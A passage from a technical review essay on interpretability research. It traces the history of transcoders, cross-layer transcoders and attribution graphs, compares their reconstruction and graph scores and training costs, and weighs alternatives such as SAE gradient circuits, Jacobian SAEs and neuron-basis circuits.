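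Nabeshima, who had also trained sparse MLPs on a story-writing model, thought Chalnev's penalty was probably too weak. With a stronger one, the copies almost disappeared and nearly all the features that fired seemed interpretable. These networks also recovered 81% to 96% of the loss, depending on the layer, where 0% means the replacement is no better than deleting the layer and 100% means the model predicts text as well as before. The two researchers used different models and measures, so their results don't settle which was right, but they do show how much the verdict could depend on the strength of the penalty.

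Dunefsky and colleagues therefore did not invent the transcoder, and they don't claim to have. Their claimed contributions are a new method for tracing circuits with transcoders, evidence that transcoders are faithful and interpretable, and case studies that show what the method can do. Nanda, who supervised the project, had suggested using transcoders to reverse-engineer features. The team heard the name "transcoder" by word of mouth at MATS, the AI safety mentoring programme where they did the work, and don't know who coined it.

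The team had expected transcoders to do worse than SAEs, because a transcoder has to learn the layer's computation as well as describe its output, which seemed harder. They were surprised that transcoders performed about as well. This is some evidence against the view that the result was obvious once someone had proposed the network.

The proposers also wanted different things from the same network. Marks and Mueller, and separately Chalnev, treated it as another way to find features. One team thought it was decent for this purpose, and the other thought it was inferior. Anthropic and Dunefsky et al. both valued it because features that bridge the MLP layer can be joined into circuits. Someone who judged transcoders only as an alternative to SAEs had little reason to continue with them.

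### From transcoders to attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues write that the core logic of their graphs is "essentially the same" as that of Dunefsky and colleagues, extended to handle CLTs. Researchers had applied the edge-scoring rule to SAE features before either paper, although it gave no fixed weights there.

Ge and colleagues (2024) also used transcoders to draw graphs for individual prompts, froze the remaining nonlinearities and studied the weights that hold across prompts. Ameisen and colleagues describe this work and Dunefsky and colleagues' as the closest to their own. They say they differ in using crosscoders to absorb redundant features, pruning the graph more globally, including error nodes, and having a more powerful interface for exploring the graph.

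The claim to error nodes is the weakest of the four. They come from Marks and colleagues (2024), who traced circuits through SAE features. The first transcoder team had also adopted them, adding them to the graph at the end of its algorithm to account for the transcoder's errors, the bias terms and the less important paths that the search had discarded. In the 2025 graphs, error nodes represent only what the CLT failed to reconstruct, so they show more clearly where the dictionary falls short.

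The change in pruning is more substantial. Dunefsky and colleagues keep only the strongest paths at each step. Suppose an early feature reaches the target by five paths of strength 0.1, and three other features each reach it by one path of strength 0.15. A search that keeps the three strongest paths loses the early feature, even though its total influence of 0.5 is greater than the other three's combined 0.45. The method in the 2025 paper adds up all the paths into an influence score before it discards anything. Dunefsky and colleagues had themselves found a case where their greedy search missed part of what the model was doing.

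The interface matters when a pruned graph still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, though it doesn't change what the graph means. The paper's contribution statement gives the interface its own heading, alongside methodology, infrastructure and case studies. The paper has 27 authors, eight of them listed as core contributors. Both facts fit a project that needed a lot of engineering, though the headings don't show how the work was divided.

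Ameisen and colleagues don't treat the CLT as indispensable either. They write that one could still learn something useful from the rest of their procedure with per-layer transcoders or even MLP neurons as the units, and they expect better methods to replace CLTs.

### A plan five months early

Much of the 2025 recipe stands in the October 2024 crosscoder note. Lindsey and colleagues observed that a strictly causal crosscoder can't capture what attention layers compute, and listed three possibilities they were exploring:

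1. Use strictly causal crosscoders for the MLP layers and treat attention as linear, by holding the attention pattern fixed for each prompt.
2. Combine strictly causal crosscoders for MLP outputs with weakly causal ones for attention outputs.
3. Develop interpretable replacements for the attention layers and combine them with strictly causal crosscoders to form a "replacement model".

Ameisen and colleagues carried out the plan with fixed attention patterns. They also used the name "replacement model", although their version does not replace attention. By 2026, the OpenMOSS team had built a version for Qwen3-1.7B that is closer to the full replacement described in October 2024.

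Lindsey and colleagues also explained that the graphs would become shorter because one feature that writes to many layers can replace a chain of SAE features. They warned in the same passage that the shorter causal account probably differs from what happens in the underlying model.

They had also tried the edge calculation on a small scale, applying it to the crosscoder that spanned a single MLP layer to work out how the layer formed new features. One new feature responded to words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional". Its strongest inputs were features that each responded to one such word in particular contexts.

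Lindsey and colleagues were already using weakly and strictly causal crosscoders to simplify their graphs when they wrote the note, and all six also co-wrote the 2025 paper, so the note was not a prediction by outsiders. It is evidence that the method developed gradually. By October 2024 they had the architecture and the treatment of attention, but they still considered how to validate the results an open question. The interventions in the 2025 paper are a partial answer.

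The table gives the earliest source for each part, as far as the researchers' own accounts allow one to trace it.

| Part | Earliest source | Date | Form in the March 2025 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse dictionary | Olshausen and Field | 1997 | Learns to predict MLP outputs |
| Frozen attention patterns | Elhage and colleagues | 2021 | Essentially unchanged |
| Unsupervised features tracked across layers | Yun and colleagues | 2021 | A feature can write in a different direction at each layer |
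| Interpretable stand-in for a network | Causal abstraction and proxy models | Early 2020s | Needs no description of the task |
| Sparse prediction of an MLP's output | Marks and Mueller, on Li's suggestion | Late 2023 | Features write to many layers |
| Transcoders as a tool for circuits | Anthropic | January 2024 | Central to the method |
| Error nodes | Marks and colleagues | 2024 | Stand only for reconstruction error |
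| Graphs of transcoder features | Dunefsky and colleagues; Ge and colleagues | 2024 | Extended to CLTs |
| CLT | Lindsey and colleagues | October 2024 | Larger, and combined with frozen attention |
| Graph-wide pruning and the interactive interface | Ameisen and colleagues | March 2025 | Introduced here |

The aim of the method, which the table leaves out, is also older than transcoders. As Ameisen and colleagues recount, Olah and others originally defined a circuit as a part of the network whose nodes are directions in activation space and whose edges are the weights between them. Researchers later loosened this definition, and many accepted edges measured by intervening on particular prompts. Transcoders brought back edges made of weights. This changed what SAE research could explain, but interpretability researchers had set that goal before they had SAEs.

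The ideal for Ameisen and colleagues is a graph whose units and edges are interpretable and hold across all inputs. They say their own graphs fall short of this because each is valid only locally.

### What the parallel proposals show

Between late 2023 and the end of 2024, at least six people or teams trained transcoders: Marks and Mueller, Anthropic, Chalnev, Nabeshima, Dunefsky and colleagues, and Ge and colleagues. When Dunefsky's team first announced its results, a commenter replied that their own group had been planning to train transcoders that week. This is strong evidence that people who already worked with SAEs could easily arrive at the idea.

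Parallel discovery mainly shows that the necessary groundwork was in place. It is weaker evidence about how important the idea was. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that scientists commonly make the same discoveries independently, both major and minor. Calculus is the standard example. SAEs for language models also had more than one independent origin, and few people would call them a trivial change for that reason.

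The proposals were also far from independent, since they built on much the same work at about the same time. Marks and Mueller largely followed Anthropic's published recipe for training SAEs, and Chalnev adapted code that Nanda had written to replicate Anthropic's results. The field was small, with about 50 full-time positions, 17 of them at Anthropic, according to the April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*.

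Several of the people involved knew each other's work directly:

- Dunefsky's team thanked Joshua Batson and Tom Henighan, both of Anthropic, for helpful discussions. Batson had co-written the January 2024 note on predicting future activations, and both men became authors of the 2025 paper.
- Nanda, who co-wrote the first full transcoder study, gave feedback on a draft of the 2025 paper.
- The authors of the 2025 paper also thanked Marks for helpful conversations.
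- Hoagy Cunningham, who had led the independent work on SAEs in 2023, was by then one of those authors.

Because of these links, we can't count six separate discoveries. For instance, a remark from Batson could have shaped the Dunefsky project, although an acknowledgement of helpful discussions doesn't establish that it did. The links only somewhat weaken the argument that a competent SAE researcher could have arrived at the transcoder, because such a researcher would have had the same literature and code. They matter more for the circuit application, because the two teams that recognised it earliest, Anthropic and Dunefsky's, were in contact.

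The proposals also differed greatly in how far their authors developed them. Training a transcoder required only a small change to existing code, and several people made that change within months. Working out the attributions, comparing transcoders with SAEs and testing the circuits took a dedicated project. Marks and Mueller had the network in 2023 but put it aside, so the idea alone evidently didn't make its value clear.

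Much less parallel work is on record for the CLT. Lindsey and colleagues mention forthcoming work by Baskaran and Sklar on sparse dictionaries that operate on several layers, and Michael Sklar later co-authored the 2025 paper. Chalnev had noticed that a feature might be spread over several consecutive MLP layers, but saw no clear way for a sparse MLP to capture it. Rival proposals may be scarce because the step to CLTs was harder to see. It could also be that few people had looked for it yet, since detailed results on per-layer transcoders had been public for only a few months.

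## How much came from the cross-layer design, and how much from scale and engineering?

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs and per-layer transcoders on the same 18-layer research model, with up to 10 million features each. The CLTs did better on every measure of reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability. But with the same number of features, a CLT has about five times as many parameters, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the design from the effect of size.

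### What improved in the graphs

The full replacement model with the largest CLT matched the original model's most likely next token on 50% of the test prompts. Agreement rose with the number of features and was higher for CLTs than for per-layer transcoders. The test used random passages but kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This filter removes easy tokens, on which even a poor replacement model would often match the original. It also removes the original model's mistakes, where its top choice may have been a near tie. The 50% figure therefore applies to moderately hard predictions and could be quite different for ordinary text.

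Three other measures describe the attribution graphs. They use the influence scores explained earlier.

- Average path length is the number of steps from the prompt's tokens to the output, averaged over all paths, with stronger paths counting for more.
- The completeness score, already used to compare pruned graphs, is the share of influential nodes' input that doesn't come from error nodes.
- The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that one can trace all the way back to the prompt's tokens. The rest starts at error nodes.

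Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, write the two scores as

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}}, \qquad \text{replacement} = \sum_{e \in E} B_{t,e}$$

Here $B_{t,v}$ is the total influence of node $v$ on the output $t$, $f_v$ is the share of $v$'s input that doesn't come from error nodes, and $E$ is the set of token embeddings. The output itself counts towards completeness with a weight of 1.

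Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for dictionaries of 10 million features:

| Measure | CLT | Per-layer transcoders | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 | An analogy about capital cities |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 | A phrase from a patent office |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 | The same phrase |

Each pair of numbers comes from a single prompt, and the "average" path length is an average over the paths in one graph. Ameisen and colleagues say that the individual graphs they link to score especially high or low, so typical gaps could be smaller than those in the table. They plot averages over their test prompts as curves, without printing the numbers, and these averages do favour CLTs. They conclude that moving from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders brought the biggest methodological improvement, with "large but diminishing returns" from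 adding features.

The two designs differ a lot in replacement score but little in completeness, and path length can explain this. If every node gets 80% of its input from features or tokens and 20% from error nodes, completeness is 0.80 however long the paths are. But the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt falls as paths get longer, from 64% (0.8²) when every path has two steps to 51% with three and 41% with four.

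The same rough calculation gives $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ for the CLT and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$ for the per-layer transcoders, close to the reported 0.61 and 0.37. The path lengths and the scores come from different prompts, so the close match is partly luck. Still, it suggests that most of the CLT's lead in replacement score comes from shorter paths, and only a little from smaller errors at each step. The paths are shorter because the CLT merges chains of similar features, which its loss rewards. Merging raises the score even if the original model does work through the longer chain.

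### The comparison at equal cost

Ameisen and colleagues also compared the designs at equal training compute. CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders on some metrics and about as well on others. Each CLT feature takes more compute to train, but a CLT needs far fewer features to reach a given level of performance. The team concludes that CLTs use compute at least as efficiently, and probably more so. They add that a group that finds per-layer transcoders easier to implement could still expect interesting results. This claim is more modest than "biggest methodological improvement", and it is the relevant one for separating the effect of the design from the effect of scale.

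The best outside check is a joint replication by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, described in *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). They trained many designs on GPT-2 for 100 million tokens each, with 131,072 features per layer for the per-layer transcoders and 32,768 for the CLTs to make the parameter counts roughly equal. The CLTs generally had better replacement scores at the same sparsity, at least up to a few hundred active features per token, and results on Llama 3.2 1B were consistent with this. The advantage therefore isn't only due to parameter count. However, *The Circuits Research Landscape* also describes per-layer transcoders as "not dramatically worse".

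The gap between CLTs and per-layer transcoders nearly disappeared on an image model. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) replaced the MLP layers of ViT-B/32 with each kind of transcoder and measured how well the model still classified images. CLTs matched or slightly beat per-layer transcoders when they replaced the MLP output only at the token that summarises the image, and the two were comparable when they replaced it at every token. Both kept accuracy close to the original when replacing only late layers, but did much worse when replacing every layer at every token. This test measured accuracy, but the CLT's main advantage in language models is in the graphs. The study continued with CLTs because their decoders show what each layer contributes to each later one.

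The joint replication also looked for ways to get the same benefit with less compute, including skip transcoders. The linear skip paths in later layers pass on an early feature's output, so a per-layer feature in effect writes to those layers too. On GPT-2, skip transcoders had lower reconstruction error than plain ones but no better replacement scores. On Llama they had some advantage, though a smaller one than CLTs. The researchers suspect that the skip path also carries errors forward from earlier layers.

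The incremental CLT reduces the number of decoders by sharing them. Each feature has one encoder and one decoder at every layer, and its activity at a layer is the sum of its encoders' outputs up to that layer. The design needs no more computation than per-layer transcoders with the same number of features. It performed about as well as per-layer transcoders with the same number of parameters, and about as well as CLTs when a skip path was added.

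Giving each feature a single decoder vector for all layers worked well only with an adjustable offset and scale for each target layer, and even then it did no better than the incremental CLT. This doesn't rule out the earlier suggestion that all features could share one linear map between each pair of layers, because such a map, unlike an offset and scale, can change a feature's direction.

None of these experiments explains why cross-layer connections help. The replication lists this as an open question, along with what the connections correspond to in the original model. One hypothesis is that they capture the linear part of an MLP layer's behaviour, but if so, skip transcoders should have done just as well.

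### How far more features help

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with 300,000 to 10 million features on the 18-layer model and 300,000 to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. The largest for Haiku had an error of 21.7%, with 235 active. Haiku's error was nearly twice as high even though its CLT had three times as many features and almost three times as many active per token, so reconstruction gets harder quickly as the model being studied grows.

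Error fell and interpretability scores rose as the dictionaries grew. The team also trained the larger dictionaries for more steps, so these gains combine the effects of size and longer training.

Zhuo and colleagues, mostly at ByteDance, separated the effect of size from that of sparsity and training length. They trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers, and gave every CLT the same 3.2 billion tokens. In one set of runs they changed only the number of features per layer, $m$, from 8,192 to 32,768. In another they changed only $k$, the average number active per layer, from 5 to 20. The share of variance that the CLT failed to explain followed two power laws:

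$$\text{unexplained variance} \propto m^{-0.16}, \qquad \text{unexplained variance} \propto k^{-0.13}$$

Doubling the dictionary size lowers the error by about 11%, and doubling the number of active features lowers it by about 9%. If the dictionary-size trend held far beyond the tested range, halving the error would take about 76 times as many features. Scale helps, but this evidence suggests that using it to get rid of error nodes would take a very large amount of compute.

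### What carried over from SAE training

Much of the CLT training recipe came from SAEs. JumpReLU and TopK were both SAE activation functions first. Zhuo and colleagues also borrowed an extra loss term from SAE research to revive features that have stopped firing. Ameisen and colleagues found that JumpReLU with the tanh penalty did modestly better than the alternatives, but they suspect other combinations could do comparably well. They aimed for a number of active features in the low hundreds because early experiments suggested this gave interpretable graphs. Their largest run on the 18-layer model used about 3 billion tokens, and their largest on Haiku used about 16 billion.

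Ordinary SAE practice was less useful for handling all the layers at once. Researchers can train per-layer transcoders in separate batches, but a CLT has to learn every layer's MLP output together, and the number of decoder weights grows with the square of the number of layers. Storage is also a problem. According to the joint replication, the activations for a billion tokens from all layers of Llama's 1-billion-parameter model take up over 130 terabytes.

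Training a CLT also increases network traffic. Anthropic divides a large dictionary's features among many chips. Each chip calculates what its own features contribute to the predicted MLP outputs, and the chips then add up their contributions over the network. A CLT feature contributes to many layers, so the chips have much more to send. Ameisen and colleagues say that each chip does as much arithmetic as it would for per-layer transcoders, but that the network load is multiplied by the number of layers. They advise anyone training a CLT to spend more time optimising network operations.

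They also describe two improvements that they did not build. The first is sparse kernels, code that loads only the decoder vectors of active features. When 88 features out of 10 million are active, nearly all the decoder's multiplications are by zero. Skipping them could in principle reduce a CLT's arithmetic by a factor of up to half the number of layers. JumpReLU complicates this a little because its usual training method also sends gradients to inactive features. The second is to divide the decoder among chips by output dimension instead of by feature, so that the chips exchange only the few active features rather than full predictions.

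EleutherAI's open training library was already using sparse kernels and a different way of dividing the decoder in 2025. Zhuo and colleagues later measured the effect of both on 128 chips. Dividing the decoder differently cut the time per training step from 1.025 to 0.552 seconds, and sparse kernels cut it further to 0.355. Together, these changes would reduce the time to train on 3.2 billion tokens from about 111 hours to 39, excluding the time to collect activations. Network traffic, the biggest difference between CLT training and per-layer training, took up only 22% of the original step.

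Ameisen and colleagues estimate the cost of training CLTs on Google's Gemma 2 models, assuming that the chips run at 50% efficiency:

| Model | Features | Training tokens | Hours on one H100 chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 |

On a machine with eight H100s, training takes about a day for the smaller model and 20 days for the larger one. The larger run uses 18 times as much compute. More features and more tokens account for a factor of 7.5, and the larger model's wider vectors and additional layers account for the remaining factor of about 2.4. A company and some university groups can manage runs of this size, but repeating them with different settings is expensive.

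### Which features to keep active

With CLTs, researchers also had to decide how the layers should share a limited number of active features, a question that doesn't arise when each layer has its own dictionary. Zhuo and colleagues compared several rules, all on CLTs with 32,768 features per layer. The graph scores are averages over 100 prompts.

| Rule | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Features that stopped firing | Replacement score | Completeness score |
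|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 41.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 3.0% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| TopK across all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 3.2% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

When every layer had ten active features, the unexplained variance was about 5% to 12% in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. When the 360 strongest features could come from anywhere in the model, the CLT used up to 14 in a middle layer and on average fewer than one in the last. This raised the replacement score by 0.04 with no extra active features, but made the reconstruction slightly worse in the last nine layers.

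Zhuo and colleagues call extending TopK to CLTs "an intuitive step". The joint replication had already tested selecting features across all layers, and the early results were competitive. Much of the progress since March 2025 has similarly consisted of adapting familiar SAE techniques to a dictionary with many layers.

JumpReLU's poor result conflicts with the joint replication, where it was the best choice for CLTs. But Zhuo and colleagues used a penalty that pushes toward a target number of active features instead of the tanh penalty, and it left 41% of the dictionary unused. Their comparison shows that this version of JumpReLU trains badly on Qwen3, but Anthropic's version may not. Results also conflict on simpler choices, such as whether to shuffle the tokens. Ameisen and colleagues found that training without shuffling made performance significantly worse, but in the joint replication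 it had little effect on the final result.

The table also shows that the JumpReLU CLT reconstructs activations worse than the TopK CLT but has a better replacement score in each layer. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to JumpReLU's larger number of active features, which gives influence more paths through the graph. There was a similar mismatch in the joint replication. Fine-tuning a skip transcoder to bring the full replacement model's predictions closer to GPT-2's reduced the divergence between them from 0.33 to 0.20, but also lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705.

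Training on the replacement score itself hasn't worked either. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports that this gave unstable and noisy results. Researchers therefore continue to train for reconstruction and use the graph scores to judge the outcome.

### Reproductions outside Anthropic

The first public tools mostly used per-layer transcoders. The *circuit-tracer* library began with per-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and a small Llama model, and added CLTs later. Google DeepMind had already released transcoders for Gemma, so researchers could draw graphs without training transcoders themselves. Some of the main findings also appeared in these smaller models. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma 2 2B activates features for Texas and then features that promote "Austin", and there is also a direct path from Dallas to Austin. The joint replication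 reports that the graphs were generally sensible, though some parts were uninterpretable or missing. But in many cases, error nodes were too common for researchers to trace the important circuits.

Other groups trained CLTs of their own. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* trained one on GPT-2 with 589,824 features, using plain ReLU for simplicity, and studied the same year-completion task that Dunefsky and colleagues had used. Some features were useful only for particular years, and others promoted large numbers whatever the starting year. One promoted even numbers after an odd year, which doesn't help with the task. This account of how GPT-2 does the task differed somewhat from the earlier one by Hanna and colleagues, and the Goodfire researchers think the features are probably narrow because the CLT was trained for sparsity.

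Draye and colleagues built CLT-Forge because open tools for training, interpreting and visualising CLTs were incomplete and poorly connected. They trained a CLT with about a million features on Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on a single machine with eight H100s. Storing activations at lower precision and compressing them reduced the data for this run from about 20 terabytes to about 4, but added a reconstruction error of 12.5%. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 across GPT-2 and Llama. These scores are higher than Anthropic's or ByteDance's, but they come from smaller models and different prompts, so they aren't comparable.

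They also believe theirs is the first open-source implementation to train CLTs on a model of this size. That is doubtful, because the joint replication had reported CLT results for the same model in 2025, and EleutherAI's library was public.

Several sets of trained CLTs are available for download. Some come from the joint replication, and Zhuo and colleagues published theirs for Qwen3-8B. Jakob Hansen trained CLTs for other Qwen3 models and describes one experiment in a comment on the forum LessWrong. He replaced the joint length of the decoder vectors in the sparsity penalty with the sum of their lengths, which removes the built-in reward for merging. The distribution of active features over the layers hardly changed, although the penalty became harder to tune. This result is informal, and he doesn't report whether the graphs became longer.

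Published applications of CLTs are still scarce because trained CLTs are so recent and costly. Draye and colleagues name only two, Goodfire's replication and the multilingual study mentioned earlier. Many applied studies use per-layer transcoders, including on models that don't process language. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) traces circuits in a model trained on data from individual cells. It uses transcoders rather than SAEs because transcoder weights describe the model's general behaviour independently of any one input. *DifFRACT* similarly uses transcoders on the image generator FLUX.1 because they make it possible to trace one feature's effect on another through an MLP layer.

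*Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) cites richer features and fewer error nodes as advantages of transcoders. It also used SAEs to trace a circuit in Gemma 2 2B for a question about which team won the German basketball league in a given year. The SAE circuit overlapped with the transcoder circuit in its more abstract features but lacked nodes in some lower layers, where the transcoders had found features for time in general and for particular years. The researchers call this comparison preliminary.

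The advantages stated in all three studies are over SAEs, and per-layer transcoders already provide them. The studies do not merge repeated features, so their graphs are likely to be longer.

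## Could circuits have been traced without transcoders?

Researchers were tracing circuits through SAE features before the first full transcoder study appeared. Others have since traced them through the model's own neurons, and a few are trying to decompose its weights. If any of these approaches gives circuits as good as a transcoder's, the transcoder was one workable choice among several, and much of what attribution graphs achieved came from the rest of the procedure.

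### SAE features and gradients

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) finds circuits without replacing any part of the model. It attaches SAEs to the residual stream and to the outputs of the attention and MLP layers.

To score a feature, they compare two prompts that differ in one respect. For subject-verb agreement, one prompt has a singular subject and the other a plural one, and the quantity to explain, $m$, is how strongly the model prefers one verb form over the other. The feature has activation $a$ on the first prompt and $a'$ on the second. It matters if setting it to $a'$ while the model processes the first prompt changes $m$. Testing every feature this way would take a separate run of the model for each, so the researchers estimate the change from a gradient:

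$$m(a') - m(a) \approx (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

The estimate fails when the response isn't a straight line. Suppose $m = \text{ReLU}(a - 2)$ and the feature drops from 3 to 0. The true change in $m$ is −1, but the gradient at $a = 3$ is 1, so the formula gives −3. A more careful version averages the gradient at several points between 3 and 0. The gradient is 1 for the first third of that interval and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/3, which gives the correct change of −1.

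Edges are computed similarly, using the gradient from a later feature back through the MLP's neurons to an earlier feature, so each edge depends on which neurons are active at the time. The method measures the MLP layer's response, whereas a transcoder would model it.

Marks and colleagues found and used these circuits without transcoders. They took a classifier that had picked up an irrelevant cue, had a person judge which features in its circuit had nothing to do with the task, and switched those features off. The classifier then generalised better. They also built a pipeline that found thousands of circuits for behaviours that no person had picked out in advance.

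An edge is still measured on one prompt or averaged over a dataset, so, as in the two-neuron example, it could vanish or change sign on a different kind of sentence. This is a minor problem for a well-defined task, because the researcher can choose prompts that cover the task, but a bigger one for an open-ended question, where the researcher has to find suitable sentences and measure again.

### Making the layer between two SAEs sparse

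Another option is to keep the SAEs and train them so that the connections between them become simple. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a method that trains two SAEs together, one on an MLP layer's input and one on its output. Each keeps only its $k$ most active features. A function $f_s$ turns input features into output features in three steps: the first SAE's decoder reconstructs the layer's input, the original MLP processes it, and the second SAE's encoder computes the output features.

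The Jacobian of this function is a table of how strongly each output feature responds to a small change in each input feature:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial f_{s,i}}{\partial s_{x,j}}$$

where $s_{x,j}$ is the activation of input feature $j$. Besides rewarding accurate reconstruction at both ends, training penalises the sum of the absolute entries of this table, divided by $k^2$. At most $k^2$ entries can be non-zero, because only $k$ features are active on each side. With $k = 32$, that means up to 1,024 connections per token, and the penalty pushes most of them towards zero. Each output feature then depends on only a few input features. The small number of active features also makes the table cheap enough to compute during training.

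Jacobian SAEs tackle the same obstacle as transcoders, but they keep the layer and look for features between which it does something simple, whereas a transcoder replaces the layer with units that cross it. The drawback is that the table still applies to only one token. If the function were exactly linear, the table would be the same for every token, and the connections would be as permanent as transcoder weights. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* reports that the function is approximately linear, which would partly solve the problem. But an entry near zero doesn't guarantee that two features are independent, because it describes the effect of a small change, and a larger change could switch on a neuron that was off.

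The method shows that researchers could make the computation itself a training target without giving up the SAE. But it came out in February 2025, after transcoders, so it isn't evidence that transcoders were unnecessary in 2024.

### Neurons as the units of a circuit

Neurons need no additional training, and the model already has fixed weights between them. Ameisen and colleagues say that most of their graph-building procedure would work with neurons too. But when they used neurons as a baseline, keeping only those whose activations exceeded a threshold, the results were clearly worse than with either kind of transcoder.

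That baseline puts neurons at some disadvantage. Dropping hundreds of weak neurons also removes their combined effect without compensating for it, whereas a transcoder learns to approximate the total with a few features. When Shabalin and Piotrowski gave neurons comparable help by adding one trained linear map, the neurons disturbed Gemma 3 4B's predictions less than a transcoder did.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* makes the stronger claim that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and builds an automatic circuit-tracing method on them. The method found small groups of neurons for the intermediate steps in questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a standard example for attribution graphs. It also found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour on the agreement task that Marks and colleagues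 had studied. Marks and colleagues had needed far more neurons than features for that task. However, the two studies used different models and scored neurons differently, and the scoring may explain more of the contrast than the neurons themselves do.

Most current language models also have a more complicated kind of neuron than the ReLU neurons in the earlier examples. It takes two readings of its input $x$ and multiplies them:

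$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x) \times (u \cdot x)$$

The first reading, along $g$, acts as a gate. SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers. With a gate reading of 2 and a second reading of 3, the activation is about 5.3. If the second reading is −3, the activation is about −5.3, and the neuron adds the opposite vector to the residual stream. One neuron can therefore serve two functions, and recent work counts its positive and negative sides as two separate poles.

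The multiplication makes circuits harder to trace because contributions to a neuron don't simply add up. Doubling both readings, to 4 and 6, raises the activation from 5.3 to 23.6. To draw linear edges, a researcher has to hold one of the two factors fixed or find some other rule for dividing the credit. Transcoder features avoid this problem because they have a single reading.

### Did researchers misread the evidence for superposition?

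Even studies sympathetic to neurons had treated them as a rough substitute for something better. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that neurons were the right units all along. He had co-written some of the papers that made superposition the standard explanation for messy neurons. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

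Cammarata starts with InceptionV1, the image model in which researchers first described these problems. One well-known neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape they share. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes suppress it. In a circuit published in 2020, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata says that nothing later in the network reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the same structure.

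Cammarata's retraining experiment is better evidence than rereading old examples. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, but kept the model's size and training data, and now rates 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons as easily interpretable. If a shortage of neurons had caused the original problem, it should have persisted, because the new network had no more neurons. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller networks had coarser concepts rather than neurons that mixed unrelated things. For example, they had one car neuron where a larger network has several for different kinds of car.

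He proposes recursive generalization as an alternative to superposition. In this account, a neuron picks up new patterns during training, each related to the one before. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected an arbitrary mixture of patterns.

For language models, the main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. It estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, but that was in an older model, GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he has since re-examined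 GPT-2 XL and puts the share with one main meaning at about 70% in a random sample of 500. Since the model was the same, a large part of the improvement must come from better tools or a more generous standard.

Critics dispute how much of the figure comes from the standard. Cammarata himself says the figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing, and he advises against relying on it too heavily. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, IBTimes UK reports. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an article in MIT Technology Review.

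A case quoted in the newsletter thezvi shows why the standard is hard to define. One neuron in a large language model fired mostly on "pr", but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses, translated the Bengali, and found "pr" words there too. Neurons may be more coherent than they look, or a determined person may be able to find a pattern in almost anything. Reading more examples can't settle which, but a description that correctly predicted where the neuron would fire next would be strong evidence for the first explanation.

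Polysemantic neurons are poor evidence for superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. In the simplest, a network has two neurons and only two features, which point along (1, 1) and (1, −1). The features are perpendicular, so they don't interfere, but both neurons respond to both features.

Neurons with clean meanings are also poor evidence against superposition, at least in the residual stream. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, and all of them write to a residual stream with 1,600 dimensions, where at most 1,600 directions can be mutually perpendicular. Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, their output vectors would have to overlap heavily, and later layers would still read a mixture. So if the essay is right that neurons don't need to be untangled, they would still interfere with each other,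 and many of the fixed weights between them would be as hard to interpret as those between transcoder features.

### Predicting what a neuron will do

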